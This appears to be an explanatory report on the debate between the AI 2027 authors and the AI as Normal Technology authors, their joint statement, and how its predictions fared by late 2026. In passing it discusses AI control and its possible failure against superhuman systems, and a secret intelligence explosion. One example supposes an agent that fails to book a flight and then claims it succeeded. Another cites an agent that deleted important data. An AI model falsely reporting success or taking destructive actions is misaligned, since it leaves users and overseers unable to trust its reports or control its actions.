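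The rest of the disagreement is harder to test by 2030. Whether an AI would want to harm people, and whether they could stop it, depends on systems that may not exist yet and a kind of emergency nobody has faced. Forecasting benchmark scores well requires knowledge of computing trends and research budgets, which may not help much with either question. Forecasts of how governments and companies react to frightening incidents are probably a better test, because the skeptics' confidence rests partly on that reaction. The question about mandatory testing is therefore more useful than its value of information suggests. The two groups' forecasts of what the US government will do differ by 70 points, so one group is bound to be badly wrong about something it claimed to understand.

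The tournament's next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential early book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. FRI plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years view existential risk differently from those who don't. That would be a fairer test than three years of mostly unrelated questions.

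## What did the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology agree on?

The joint statement of November 2025 grew out of two rival accounts of AI's future, AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology. They had come out two weeks apart in April 2025, by coincidence, and already had large audiences. The two teams had debated each other several times before a researcher from neither team got them to write down what they agreed on. FRI, by contrast, had chosen its participants and given them questions to answer.

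### What each side thinks sets the pace

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI systems to do AI research. Better AI speeds up the research, which produces better AI. They measure this speedup with a "progress multiplier." A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI's help achieves as much as a week and a half without it. In the story, the multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027.

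In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain gets a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The company runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times. But the multiplier rises only to 4, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and other parts of research slow the work down. For example, the AI is still weak at judging which experiments are worth running. OpenBrain then uses its coders to build training exercises for the missing skills, and over the course of 2027 its AI overtakes all humans at all tasks.

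The multiplier covers only improvements in algorithms, which the team thinks make up about half of current AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power. A high multiplier also doesn't remove diminishing returns or physical limits. If research at ordinary speed would run into them after five to ten years, research at 100 times the speed would run into them after 18 to 37 days.

The AI 2027 team later added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their median dates were somewhat later. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague account is more likely to be true, but that a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if that particular story is unlikely. After finishing the scenario's first ending, the team wrote a second because they also wanted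 to show a more hopeful way things could go.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

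*AI as Normal Technology* emphasizes how long it takes for an invention to have effects. In slides of the same name for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: new methods, products that use them, early adoption, and adaptation by organizations and institutions. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factories, for example, had to reorganize before they could benefit fully from electricity. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

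Slow adoption also slows invention. Narayanan thinks AI can no longer advance by learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, which requires people to use it in real settings. Self-driving cars improved this way, as each better version could drive in more realistic conditions and give engineers better data for the next one. The process took more than two decades because safety limited how much engineers could expand the driving in each round.

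Kokotajlo's team doubts that such limits will hold. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an early reply to the essay from the AI Futures Project, they point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Self-driving cars may therefore have progressed slowly only because current AI learns inefficiently from data, which could change. They also expect the most aggressive adopters to set the pace, especially AI companies, which face little regulation and know how to use their own products. They think a company with superintelligent AI could use it to get past the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

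Narayanan and Kapoor felt that this reply mostly talked past them. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say they don't expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep designing better AI systems, to lead to superintelligence. They think the main bottlenecks are outside the technology, where a better technical design can't remove them. Kokotajlo's team thinks a great deal depends on whether AI can automate AI research, but Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI's effects to arrive slowly either way. They also warned against combining parts of the two views, because each is a coherent picture of cause and effect and a mix of the two may contradict itself.

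### From a workshop to a joint statement

Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, trace their statement to a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Kapoor, Larsen and Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning and computer security researcher, all attended. Over two days, they looked for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none, although they disagreed "wildly" about the long run.

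*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which Larsen co-authored, is CSET's own account of the workshop. Participants from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society spent a day and a half behind closed doors discussing how far AI could automate AI research. Those with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to superintelligence or slower progress that would level off while AI was still worse than people in some important areas.

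The participants often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation would proceed. Toner and colleagues describe four possibilities:

- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the research and makes it 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive. Bottlenecks appear, but the faster research soon overcomes them.
- **Fizzle:** AI does a growing share here too, but each improvement contributes too little to the next one, and progress levels off early.
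- **Amdahl's law:** AI automates some activities, such as writing code, but the ones it can't automate limit the overall pace. The name comes from a rule in computer science about speeding up only part of a system.
- **Expanding pie:** As AI takes over existing tasks, researchers find that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

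CSET adapted its diagrams of the last two from a post by Kapoor. All four could look much the same for the first few years, since AI gradually takes over more of the work in each. Toner and colleagues also show how both groups can fit awkward evidence into their views. When AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress may see a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress may blame the software that connects the AI to the computer, and predict that better tools will soon fix the problem. People can expect nearly the same next three years and still have opposite views about what comes afterward, which helps explain why the search for near-term disagreements failed.

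Carlini brought the two teams together and wrote a first draft based on his conversations with them at CSET, at a conference called the Curve, and elsewhere. The others revised it several times until they felt it represented their views, and *Asterisk* published it on November 12, 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, three of the five *AI 2027* authors, took part. Scott Alexander, whom Narayanan and Kapoor had singled out for talking past them in his arguments, did not.

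### Five shared forecasts

Several of the forecasts depend on what "strong AGI" means. In the text Asterisk published, the authors describe it as "humans in the cloud," meaning AI systems that can learn, adapt to new situations, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people can do, equally well, faster and more cheaply.

**Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology.** Both sides expect that when AI learns to do a task, the people who did it will probably be able to switch to another. They also expect that automating part of AI research will speed up research overall only moderately, because something else will become the bottleneck. AI, they think, will mostly be a tool that can't work alone for long periods, and industries will hand tasks over gradually as they come to trust it and build the systems they need.

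Kokotajlo's team added in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, particularly if it matches top humans at most jobs long before it matches them at nearly all jobs. Without this footnote, the main claim would be hard to reconcile with AI 2027, in which OpenBrain's research runs at four times its usual speed while its AI is still poor at choosing experiments. That AI isn't strong AGI by the statement's definition, but a fourfold speedup is hardly moderate.

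Both sides agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed within the next decade. Workers have stayed ahead of past automation by moving to new tasks, but they could not do so with strong AGI, which by definition would be at least as adaptable as the best people.

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this because they don't expect it to happen. In their view, whether a system counts as strong AGI depends partly on its environment. They don't think a company can build it in a lab by making language models larger, because it will need feedback from the real world, which takes time. They say that if strong AGI arrived within ten years, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. If it came more gradually, their framework might still help, though they consider that endpoint too distant to plan for. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think strong AGI will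 more likely than not arrive within the decade. As with the conditional forecasts in FRI's project, the two sides agree about what would follow from an event but disagree about how likely it is.

**AI will soon max out most existing benchmarks.** Both sides think AI will likely match or beat human experts on most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, within a few years. They call it only possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single system will do this on every capability benchmark mentioned in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, without special tuning for each test. Those benchmarks include Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects, and SWE-Bench, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems.

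Narayanan and Kapoor think these benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they don't measure the ability people care about. One of Narayanan's examples is the bar exam, which AI can pass, although lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. An AI could likewise be superhuman on SWE-Bench and still be unable to replace a software engineer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. This is a more definite timescale than they had given before. Kokotajlo's team had complained that they couldn't get the pair to commit to one, and had to guess at 50 to 100 years from a historical analogy in the essay.

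Kokotajlo's team agrees that there is an important gap between test scores and practical usefulness, but thinks it is smaller than "AI as Normal Technology" suggests. They regard some benchmarks, such as the research engineering benchmark RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

**AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived.** None of the authors would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They contrast AI with a human travel agent, who might pick a departure time you dislike but won't send you to London by accident. An AI might get lost in the website for no obvious reason, fail to book anything, and then claim that it had. It could do well on average and still make worse mistakes than any person would, because unusual errors are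 numerous and hard to eliminate. The authors expect AI to be useful where people can check its work, but think it may still be too unreliable for settings that demand very high assurance.

Both sides also agree that the world in early 2029 will probably look basically as it did in 2025. They expect that people will still do most jobs and that AI won't be able to discover new science independently. The mathematical results of late 2026 have already cast doubt on the last prediction.

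Narayanan and Kapoor have no difficulty with this forecast, since they don't expect strong AGI anytime soon. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree "only barely." They consider strong AGI in 2027 plausible but earlier than their median dates, which had moved later since April:

| Author | Median date for strong AGI, April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |
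| Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI moved from 2028 in April to 2030, which his team put down to events since April and improvements to their forecasting model. His new median is close to the edge of the shared forecast that strong AGI will probably arrive no earlier than 2029, which he could not have agreed to in April. The two sides also differ on how long the everyday failures will last. Kokotajlo's team thinks developers could plausibly fix them within five years and probably will within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

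**AI will matter at least as much as the internet.** The two sides disagree widely about how much more it will matter. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work after the industrial revolution. But they expect slow adoption to set the pace of its impact, and they think people will still have plenty to do, including controlling AI and deciding how to use it. Kokotajlo's team expects AI to go very quickly from being as important as the internet to being more important than any previous technology.

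### Six points on safety and policy

The remaining points are mostly recommendations. The authors chose measures they considered sensible whichever side turned out to be right about the future.

**Alignment is unsolved.** The authors agree that nobody has aligned current AI systems with people's values and expectations, and that on the present course AI will stay misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect. They want more alignment research, including ways to read a model's written reasoning and understand its internal workings. Meanwhile, they think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is.

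This strong shared claim leaves open whether alignment is essential. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is helpful, but that other forms of control will also help manage AI's effects. Their earlier newsletter guide went further, arguing that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard. Their essay gave the example of phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Email filters, browser warnings and user training protect best against it. Trying to build a writing tool that refuses to compose such messages works less well, because the same text can be harmless when someone else uses it.

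Kokotajlo's team accepts control as an approach for weaker AI but expects it to fail as systems become more superhuman. In their reply to the essay, they compared ordinary cybersecurity with espionage. A good spam filter may stop a common criminal, but a spy agency with good computer security still has to worry about whether its own employees are working for the enemy. They think control can give people time to solve alignment but can't replace it. The two sides disagree about control because they expect different kinds of AI. Kokotajlo's team concedes that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as they think Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

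Both sides oppose giving current AI autonomous control over things like nuclear weapons, data centers, technology companies and government decisions. The only reservation comes from Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, the more worried side. They think it might eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI, once someone has rigorously shown that it is aligned or adequately controlled, but say that nobody is close to showing this. They expect AI to become much more capable than people, so they have to consider whether it should ever take charge, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain a human job.

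**Transparency, auditing and government expertise are valuable.** The joint statement lists transparency and auditing as one point and government expertise as another, and neither side attached a reservation to either. The authors want developers of the most advanced AI to have to disclose their safety measures and to publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe. Independent auditors should test the systems during training as well as at the end. The authors also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and "safe harbors" for outside researchers who study safety. Governments should build enough technical expertise to follow AI's progress and spread, evaluate models that affect national security, and coordinate defenses that AI companies can't put in place themselves.

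Both sides have clear reasons to support this. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay had already called for governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty, and Kokotajlo's team wants outsiders to know if AI research suddenly accelerates. Participants in the CSET workshop also generally favored more transparency, but disagreed about how much should be mandatory. According to Toner and colleagues, some participants with government experience said that AI companies were already willing to share information informally. Strict legal requirements could make the companies more guarded by giving their lawyers more say.

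**The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.** Narayanan had already been urging governments to promote AI's adoption, so he and Kapoor conceded little by agreeing. Both sides say that wider use brings immediate benefits, helps people learn about AI's strengths and risks, and lets defenders use it against threats such as cyberattacks, but they don't recommend "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible." The support of Kokotajlo's team is consistent with their scenario, in which the danger comes more from research inside one company than from the products it sells. The public has a better chance of noticing what AI can do if it uses systems close to the most advanced ones.

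**A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.** An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI's abilities caused by AI improving itself. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain decides not to release its January 2027 model, and only a small circle of staff and officials, along with some Chinese spies, know its full capabilities. Both sides agree that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic, because outsiders could not oversee it or coordinate a response. They want companies to tell the public promptly about new capabilities, the rules they try to instill in their models, how they control those models, and relevant safety incidents and test results.

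Kokotajlo's team expects automated research to lead to an intelligence explosion, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other factors, such as a lack of real-world data, to hold it back. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, so they have their own reason to want early warning of it. The workshop's participants also disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion was, but they broadly agreed that it was possible and that people should start preparing.

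### What the authors left out

The joint statement contains no probability of catastrophe, so nobody can use it to place the two teams on the same scale as FRI's participants. The teams were unlikely to agree on a figure, since Narayanan and Kapoor had rejected such estimates as a basis for policy in their essay. They argued that AI catastrophe has no useful class of similar past events and no precise model, so estimates rest on personal judgment and can differ between forecasters by orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo's team replied that forecasters face much the same problem with nuclear war, and that a risk can deserve attention even when nobody can measure it well.

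The authors also take no position on whether to slow or pause AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In his slides, Narayanan says that many of these measures would concentrate power in governments and large companies, and that limiting who can have advanced AI makes any eventual shock more sudden. *AI 2027* has a "slowdown" ending, but its authors say they were trying to predict events, not recommend a course of action.

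This omission limits how a government could use the last of the eleven points. It would know to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, but not whether to respond by publicizing it, restricting the company's computing power or ordering the work to stop. Any of these might be reasonable in an emergency, but the two teams would probably disagree about which situations are emergencies.

Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in September that a narrower agreement was worth having. They wrote that even the relatively easy policies both sides support will be a huge challenge to carry out, and that if those fail, there is little hope for the far more radical ones. The two teams also said they were still working together on ways to measure which of the two futures they had described was coming true.

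## How much do the two author teams really agree, and have their shared predictions held?

The two teams signed eleven points, but many of them required no concession from either side. A few follow largely from the definition of strong AGI, several are only claims that an outcome is possible, and each team has its own reasons to support most of the recommendations. The statement also contains some firm predictions, and by December 2026 part of what the authors expected already looks wrong.

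### Agreement by definition

The authors expect AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. But that second conclusion mostly follows from how they define strong AGI. They define it as being as good as top people at learning new tasks, so displaced workers would have no new jobs to move to.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) makes a similar complaint about the whole debate. theahura argues that it is "almost tautological" that no jobs will be left if AI will do everything a person can do, but better, and that some will be left if it won't. The only remaining disagreement is then whether AI's abilities will ever cover the full human range. theahura thinks they will, because companies can pay people to record themselves doing any task and then train AI on the recordings.

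Narayanan and Kapoor see a different dispute, over how quickly capable AI will change the economy. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a July keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan agreed with people who say AGI is already here, in the sense that today's models could eventually transform the economy even if they never improved. He expects this to take a couple of decades because AI is unreliable, fits badly into existing systems, lacks professionals' unwritten knowledge, and faces regulation. So he could accept theahura's claim about capabilities and still expect slow change. This disagreement is hard to see in the joint statement because it defines strong AGI as already matching top people at reliability and adaptation, which removes some of the barriers that he expects to slow change.

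The first point does include some claims about how much AI speeds up research, how long it can work alone and how quickly industries adopt it, and these could turn out false.

### Agreement that something is possible

Suppose Kokotajlo gave a 25% chance that AI will still bungle flight bookings at the end of 2029, and Narayanan gave 90%. Neither would be very surprised if it happened, so both could sign the statement even though their estimates differ by 65 percentage points. The authors did not give their actual estimates.

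No test score could disprove the most specific benchmark claim either, because the authors only call it "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 AI will beat experts on every benchmark they list. They also agree that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, but both teams' forecasts easily exceed that minimum.

The two teams make stronger claims on a few points. Both expect most existing benchmarks to saturate within a few years, meaning that AI will match or beat human experts on them. They also think that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 AI will not be able to discover new science independently.

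A commenter on the Asterisk text asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The same commenter asked Kokotajlo's team whether AI would still count as normal if it did 60–70% of the tasks in AI research while people supplied the creative ideas. The eleven points don't address either question. Another commenter welcomed the statement because some people use disagreement among experts as a reason to abandon caution.

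### One recommendation, two reasons

Both teams want safeguards besides alignment, such as monitoring AI systems and limiting what they can control. For AI around human level, the teams would probably recommend much the same precautions.

Kokotajlo's team expects these safeguards to give humanity more time but to fail against strongly superhuman AI. The AI Futures Project explains that in the team's scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to muddle through.

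Narayanan and Kapoor think safeguards other than alignment can keep working, and that depending on alignment can even reduce safety. To judge whether a request is malicious, a model would need to know a lot about the person making it. Giving it that information would violate least privilege, the security principle that a program should have access only to what it needs for its job. In his keynote, Narayanan also objected to the future that alignment is supposed to make safe. He said that a world where AI systems owned companies and hired and fired people would be dystopian even if the systems were aligned, because it would damage human dignity and democratic government. People who treat this future as inevitable and hope alignment will fix it seemed to him "against safety, not for safety."

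The shared advice on alignment therefore holds only up to some level of capability, which the authors don't specify. If AI became far more capable than people, Kokotajlo's team would no longer trust the outside safeguards, while Narayanan and Kapoor would want to strengthen them and keep people in charge. A government that had followed both teams' advice until then would have to choose which team to follow.

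People can also support the same policies for a third reason. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a LessWrong post with nearly the same title as theahura's, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right because AI is *not* normal. Its author wants the United States and its allies to strengthen their defenses as fast as possible and keep control of the technology. Narayanan strongly disagrees with racing other countries to AGI, since he doesn't think any single milestone will unlock AI's economic benefits. People who agree on a general policy for such different reasons may want quite different versions of it.

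The two teams left the hardest policy question, whether to restrict AI development, out of their statement, but the dispute came up anyway in May 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI may not be a normal technology, since cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. He accepted the normal-technology view of jobs but thought AI's unpredictable new abilities justified "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies can release. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that such measures restrict people who haven't caused any harm, address harms that may never happen, and often bypass ordinary lawmaking. They preferred resilience, meaning many separate defenses across society. But they acknowledged that slow adoption, which is central to their economic argument, doesn't protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an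 organization to adapt.

They were less opposed to voluntary testing of models before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. Kokotajlo's team has been modeling policies that would slow the leading companies by reducing the computing power available for AI development. Both teams might support the testing, but they would probably disagree about reducing computing power.

### Is there common ground without a middle ground?

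Two months before the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in AI as Normal Technology that a middle ground between their view and AI 2027 is surprisingly hard to find. Each side has its own account of what sets the pace, and neither explains why superintelligence would arrive in, say, 2050. Someone who picks that date as a compromise still has to explain what would cause it. Narayanan and Kapoor added that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

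This doesn't conflict with the joint statement, because its eleven points are claims that both positions already support, not a third position in the middle. The pair announced the upcoming statement in the same guide. The blog post *On different worldviews*, whose author leans toward the normal-technology side, had also found that the camps differed less in their concrete predictions than in how they saw the world.

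There is more tension over long-range forecasts. When the AI 2027 authors asked what the world would look like in 2035 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that such scenario forecasting is only meaningful within the other side's worldview. Two months later, they said that people would outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Although this is a minimum rather than a scenario, it is still a forecast that extends into the 2070s, decades beyond the years they had declined to describe.

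### The predictions after a year

The next table gives the statement's main predictions and their position in December 2026:

| Shared prediction | How firm | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI can't work alone for long periods | Expected | Wrong for some kinds of task |
| AI speeds up AI research, but not dramatically | Expected | Plausible in mid-2026; now in doubt |
| Industries adopt AI gradually | Expected | Holding |
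| Most existing benchmarks saturate within a few years | Expected | On course |
| One system saturates every listed benchmark by 2027 or 2028 | Possible | Open |
| AI still fails at everyday tasks at the end of 2029 | Not surprising | Open; reliability has improved slowly |
| Strong AGI doesn't arrive before 2029 | Probable | Open |
| In early 2029, AI can't independently discover new science | Expected | Wrong, unless "independently" rules out human guidance |

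The prediction about working alone was in doubt within six months. In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing with three colleagues, pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't defined what counted as human help. Google also hadn't released the code, so nobody outside the company could check whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems online. But all five accepted that there was "mounting evidence" of agents working with little or no help on certain tasks for very long periods. That evidence doesn't refute the broader claim that AI will *mostly* be a tool, but it makes the specific prediction about long periods hard to defend without saying that it was only ever about some tasks.

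The prediction about research speed held up better, at least until the summer. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median estimate that AI doubled the speed of coding at the leading companies. Research as a whole would speed up less, since coding is only part of it. In November, Anthropic warned in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI," as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #193*. That is almost exactly what both teams said would not happen before strong AGI, though the warning is weaker evidence than a measurement because companies have legal reasons to mention anything that might go wrong.

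The prediction of gradual adoption has the most support. Thompson, though a critic of the normal-technology view of risk, agreed in May that US economic growth was ordinary, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI.

Benchmark scores have risen quickly. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its Claude Fable 5.2 model scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam. The best score on the full test was 8% when its creators described it in early 2025. The authors judge saturation by comparing a model with the best human experts on the same questions, and experts make mistakes too, so a model can saturate a benchmark without scoring 100%. But a high score on one exam does little to show whether a single system can saturate the whole list, which also includes long software and research tasks.

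### Can AI book the flight yet?

The authors predicted continued failures at booking, buying and filing taxes because they thought rare errors would be hard to eliminate. The best evidence on this comes from a Princeton team led by Narayanan, who described the results in his keynote. The researchers tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and measured reliability separately from accuracy. They used 10 to 12 measures of four things:

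- whether an agent gives the same result each time
- whether it copes with small changes in its surroundings
- whether it can tell afterward if it succeeded
- whether people can recover from its mistakes

An accuracy score can hide these differences. An agent that scores 70% might get the same 70% of tasks right every time, so a business could safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which would make it nearly useless for unsupervised work. Narayanan reported that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these cases.

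Accuracy rose sharply over the two years, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. At that rate, reliability would gain roughly another 9 to 17 points by the end of 2029, which might still leave an AI much less reliable than a human travel agent. Narayanan also mentioned companies that rushed to automate their work and then faced unexpected costs and legal liability, for example after an agent deleted important data.

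This supports the authors' reasoning more than it tests their prediction. The researchers measured agents on two benchmarks, not on a large sample of people's real bookings and tax returns, and companies have released stronger models since July. Narayanan also has a stake in the result, since unreliability is one of his main reasons for expecting slow adoption. Kokotajlo's team could accept all of these results and still expect rapid improvement once AI speeds up its own development.

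### What counts as independent discovery?

The prediction about science has fared worst. In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Claude supplied a decisive idea that people did not have, while a person chose the problem and guided the search. If that counts as AI discovering something "independently", the prediction failed more than two years early. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that within days Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, so AI also did some of the tidying up.

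On a stricter reading, an independent scientist decides which questions are worth asking, plans the work and carries it out without guidance. Alpöge did some of this for the Riemann proof, so that result doesn't settle the matter. The authors could also say that by "science" they meant studying the physical world. A proof needs no laboratory, but a new drug may need 10 to 15 years of trials with thousands of people, as Narayanan often points out. Both readings are reasonable, but neither was in the statement, and adopting them only after AI had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics would be too convenient.

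In July, Narayanan said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great moments of insight in human science, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow areas such as the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He presented this as a hypothesis that needed testing. He also said that AI is much better at tasks whose results can be checked. The autumn's proofs fit this well, since a computer can verify every step, but he greatly underestimated how much AI could do on such tasks.

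The two teams' agreement did not make their forecast especially reliable, even though each side had reason to look for the other's mistakes, because both were looking at the same models and test results in November 2025. They had also looked for disagreements about the near future and found none, so neither team argued that AI would soon make major discoveries. Both were wrong, but not necessarily to the same degree. Fast progress in mathematics fits better with the expectations of Kokotajlo's team, who had agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

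### Did either team change its conclusions?

Kokotajlo's team has changed its dates twice, in opposite directions. By November 2025, their median dates for strong AGI had moved later by two to four years. After news articles reported on the later dates, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published a piece in January correcting what they saw as common misunderstandings. Their record of past forecasts showed gradual shifts rather than a sudden retreat.

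A few months later, the dates moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives new medians for an "Automated Coder," the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the statement's strong AGI, also moved about a year and a half earlier.

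One reason was that METR's measurements showed the length of coding task AI could handle was growing faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland had thought. Kokotajlo now expected it to double every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5. Both had assumed 5.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the bar for an Automated Coder. He had thought such an AI would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but now thought one-year tasks would be enough. The rapid growth in revenue from coding agents was another reason.

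By the summer update, the team had started to rely more on a different measure, uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

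The forecast date depends a lot on the starting uplift. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 would delay the date by about a year. Anthropic's staff put their average uplift at 4, which would bring the date forward by about eight months. Kokotajlo found it encouraging that uplift, revenue and METR's task lengths all gave him similar dates, but he had chosen the inputs for all three. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views.

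The new dates are also not quite comparable with those in the joint statement. Kokotajlo and colleagues now forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, for example. They admitted that they had not made this clear before and that some of them had been making different assumptions. Someone could therefore agree with them about the technology and still expect strong AGI later than they forecast.

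The AI 2027 team estimated that events were moving at about 70–90% of the speed in their scenario. Their predictions about politics and society had been less accurate than those about technology. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into a national effort, but this had not happened, and the survey they had chosen to track public attention to AI showed no increase. Narayanan and Kapoor had noticed the same pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like. They called its technical predictions "eerily accurate," but thought its predictions about society had pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. This record gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nobody can work out AI's social effects from its capabilities alone, but it does not show that those effects will be slow.

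Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position on recursive self-improvement, though less than their quotes might suggest. In 2025 Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that it would not be an exception to the usual patterns of technological change, and he and Kapoor wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to it. In July 2026 he said their framework was correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, gave recursive self-improvement as an example, and called it achievable in the lab. But they had already conceded in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened, and Narayanan still argued in 2026 that it wouldn't suddenly put everyone out of work.

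Neither team has changed its main conclusion. In June 2026, Kapoor and Kokotajlo appeared together on the technology podcast Hard Fork (2026). Kapoor still expected AI to spread like a normal technology, while Kokotajlo still thought an unprecedented acceleration was imminent. Narayanan made the normal-technology case again in October on The Ezra Klein Show, in the episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), a month after AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

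He and Kapoor had said in advance that this kind of news shouldn't matter much. They predict slow effects rather than slow progress in the lab, so they wrote in 2025 that a disappointing model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, nor a breakthrough make anyone more skeptical of it. The only technical development they have singled out as a threat to their thesis is recursive self-improvement, and Narayanan thinks companies could use the term for very different things. It might mean an AI that tries many small changes to its own design and keeps the ones that work, which he considers an old technique, or it might mean replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. A company could announce the first while the second was still far away, and the two teams would then have to argue about which one had happened.

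## Have other exchanges or shared tests done better?

Kokotajlo, Narayanan and other prominent voices on AI risk have also taken part in smaller exchanges. Some of these produced a sharper test or a more detailed policy than the joint statement did, but none has clearly changed anyone's main conclusion. This table compares three exchanges and one research project:

| Exchange | Shared claims | Agreed test | Changed beliefs |
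|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, Ngo and Christiano, 2021 | None set out jointly | A wager on an AI olympiad gold | Christiano promised to update; unclear whether he did |
| Ball and Kokotajlo, 2024 | Four transparency measures | None | None reported |
| Cotra and Narayanan, 2025 | Outsiders should see how AI companies use AI | None, but Narayanan named evidence that would move him | None reported |
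| CRUX project, 2026 | Its authors disagree about why AI failed | Repeated experiments, without predictions from the AI 2027 team | None reported |

### The search for a bet

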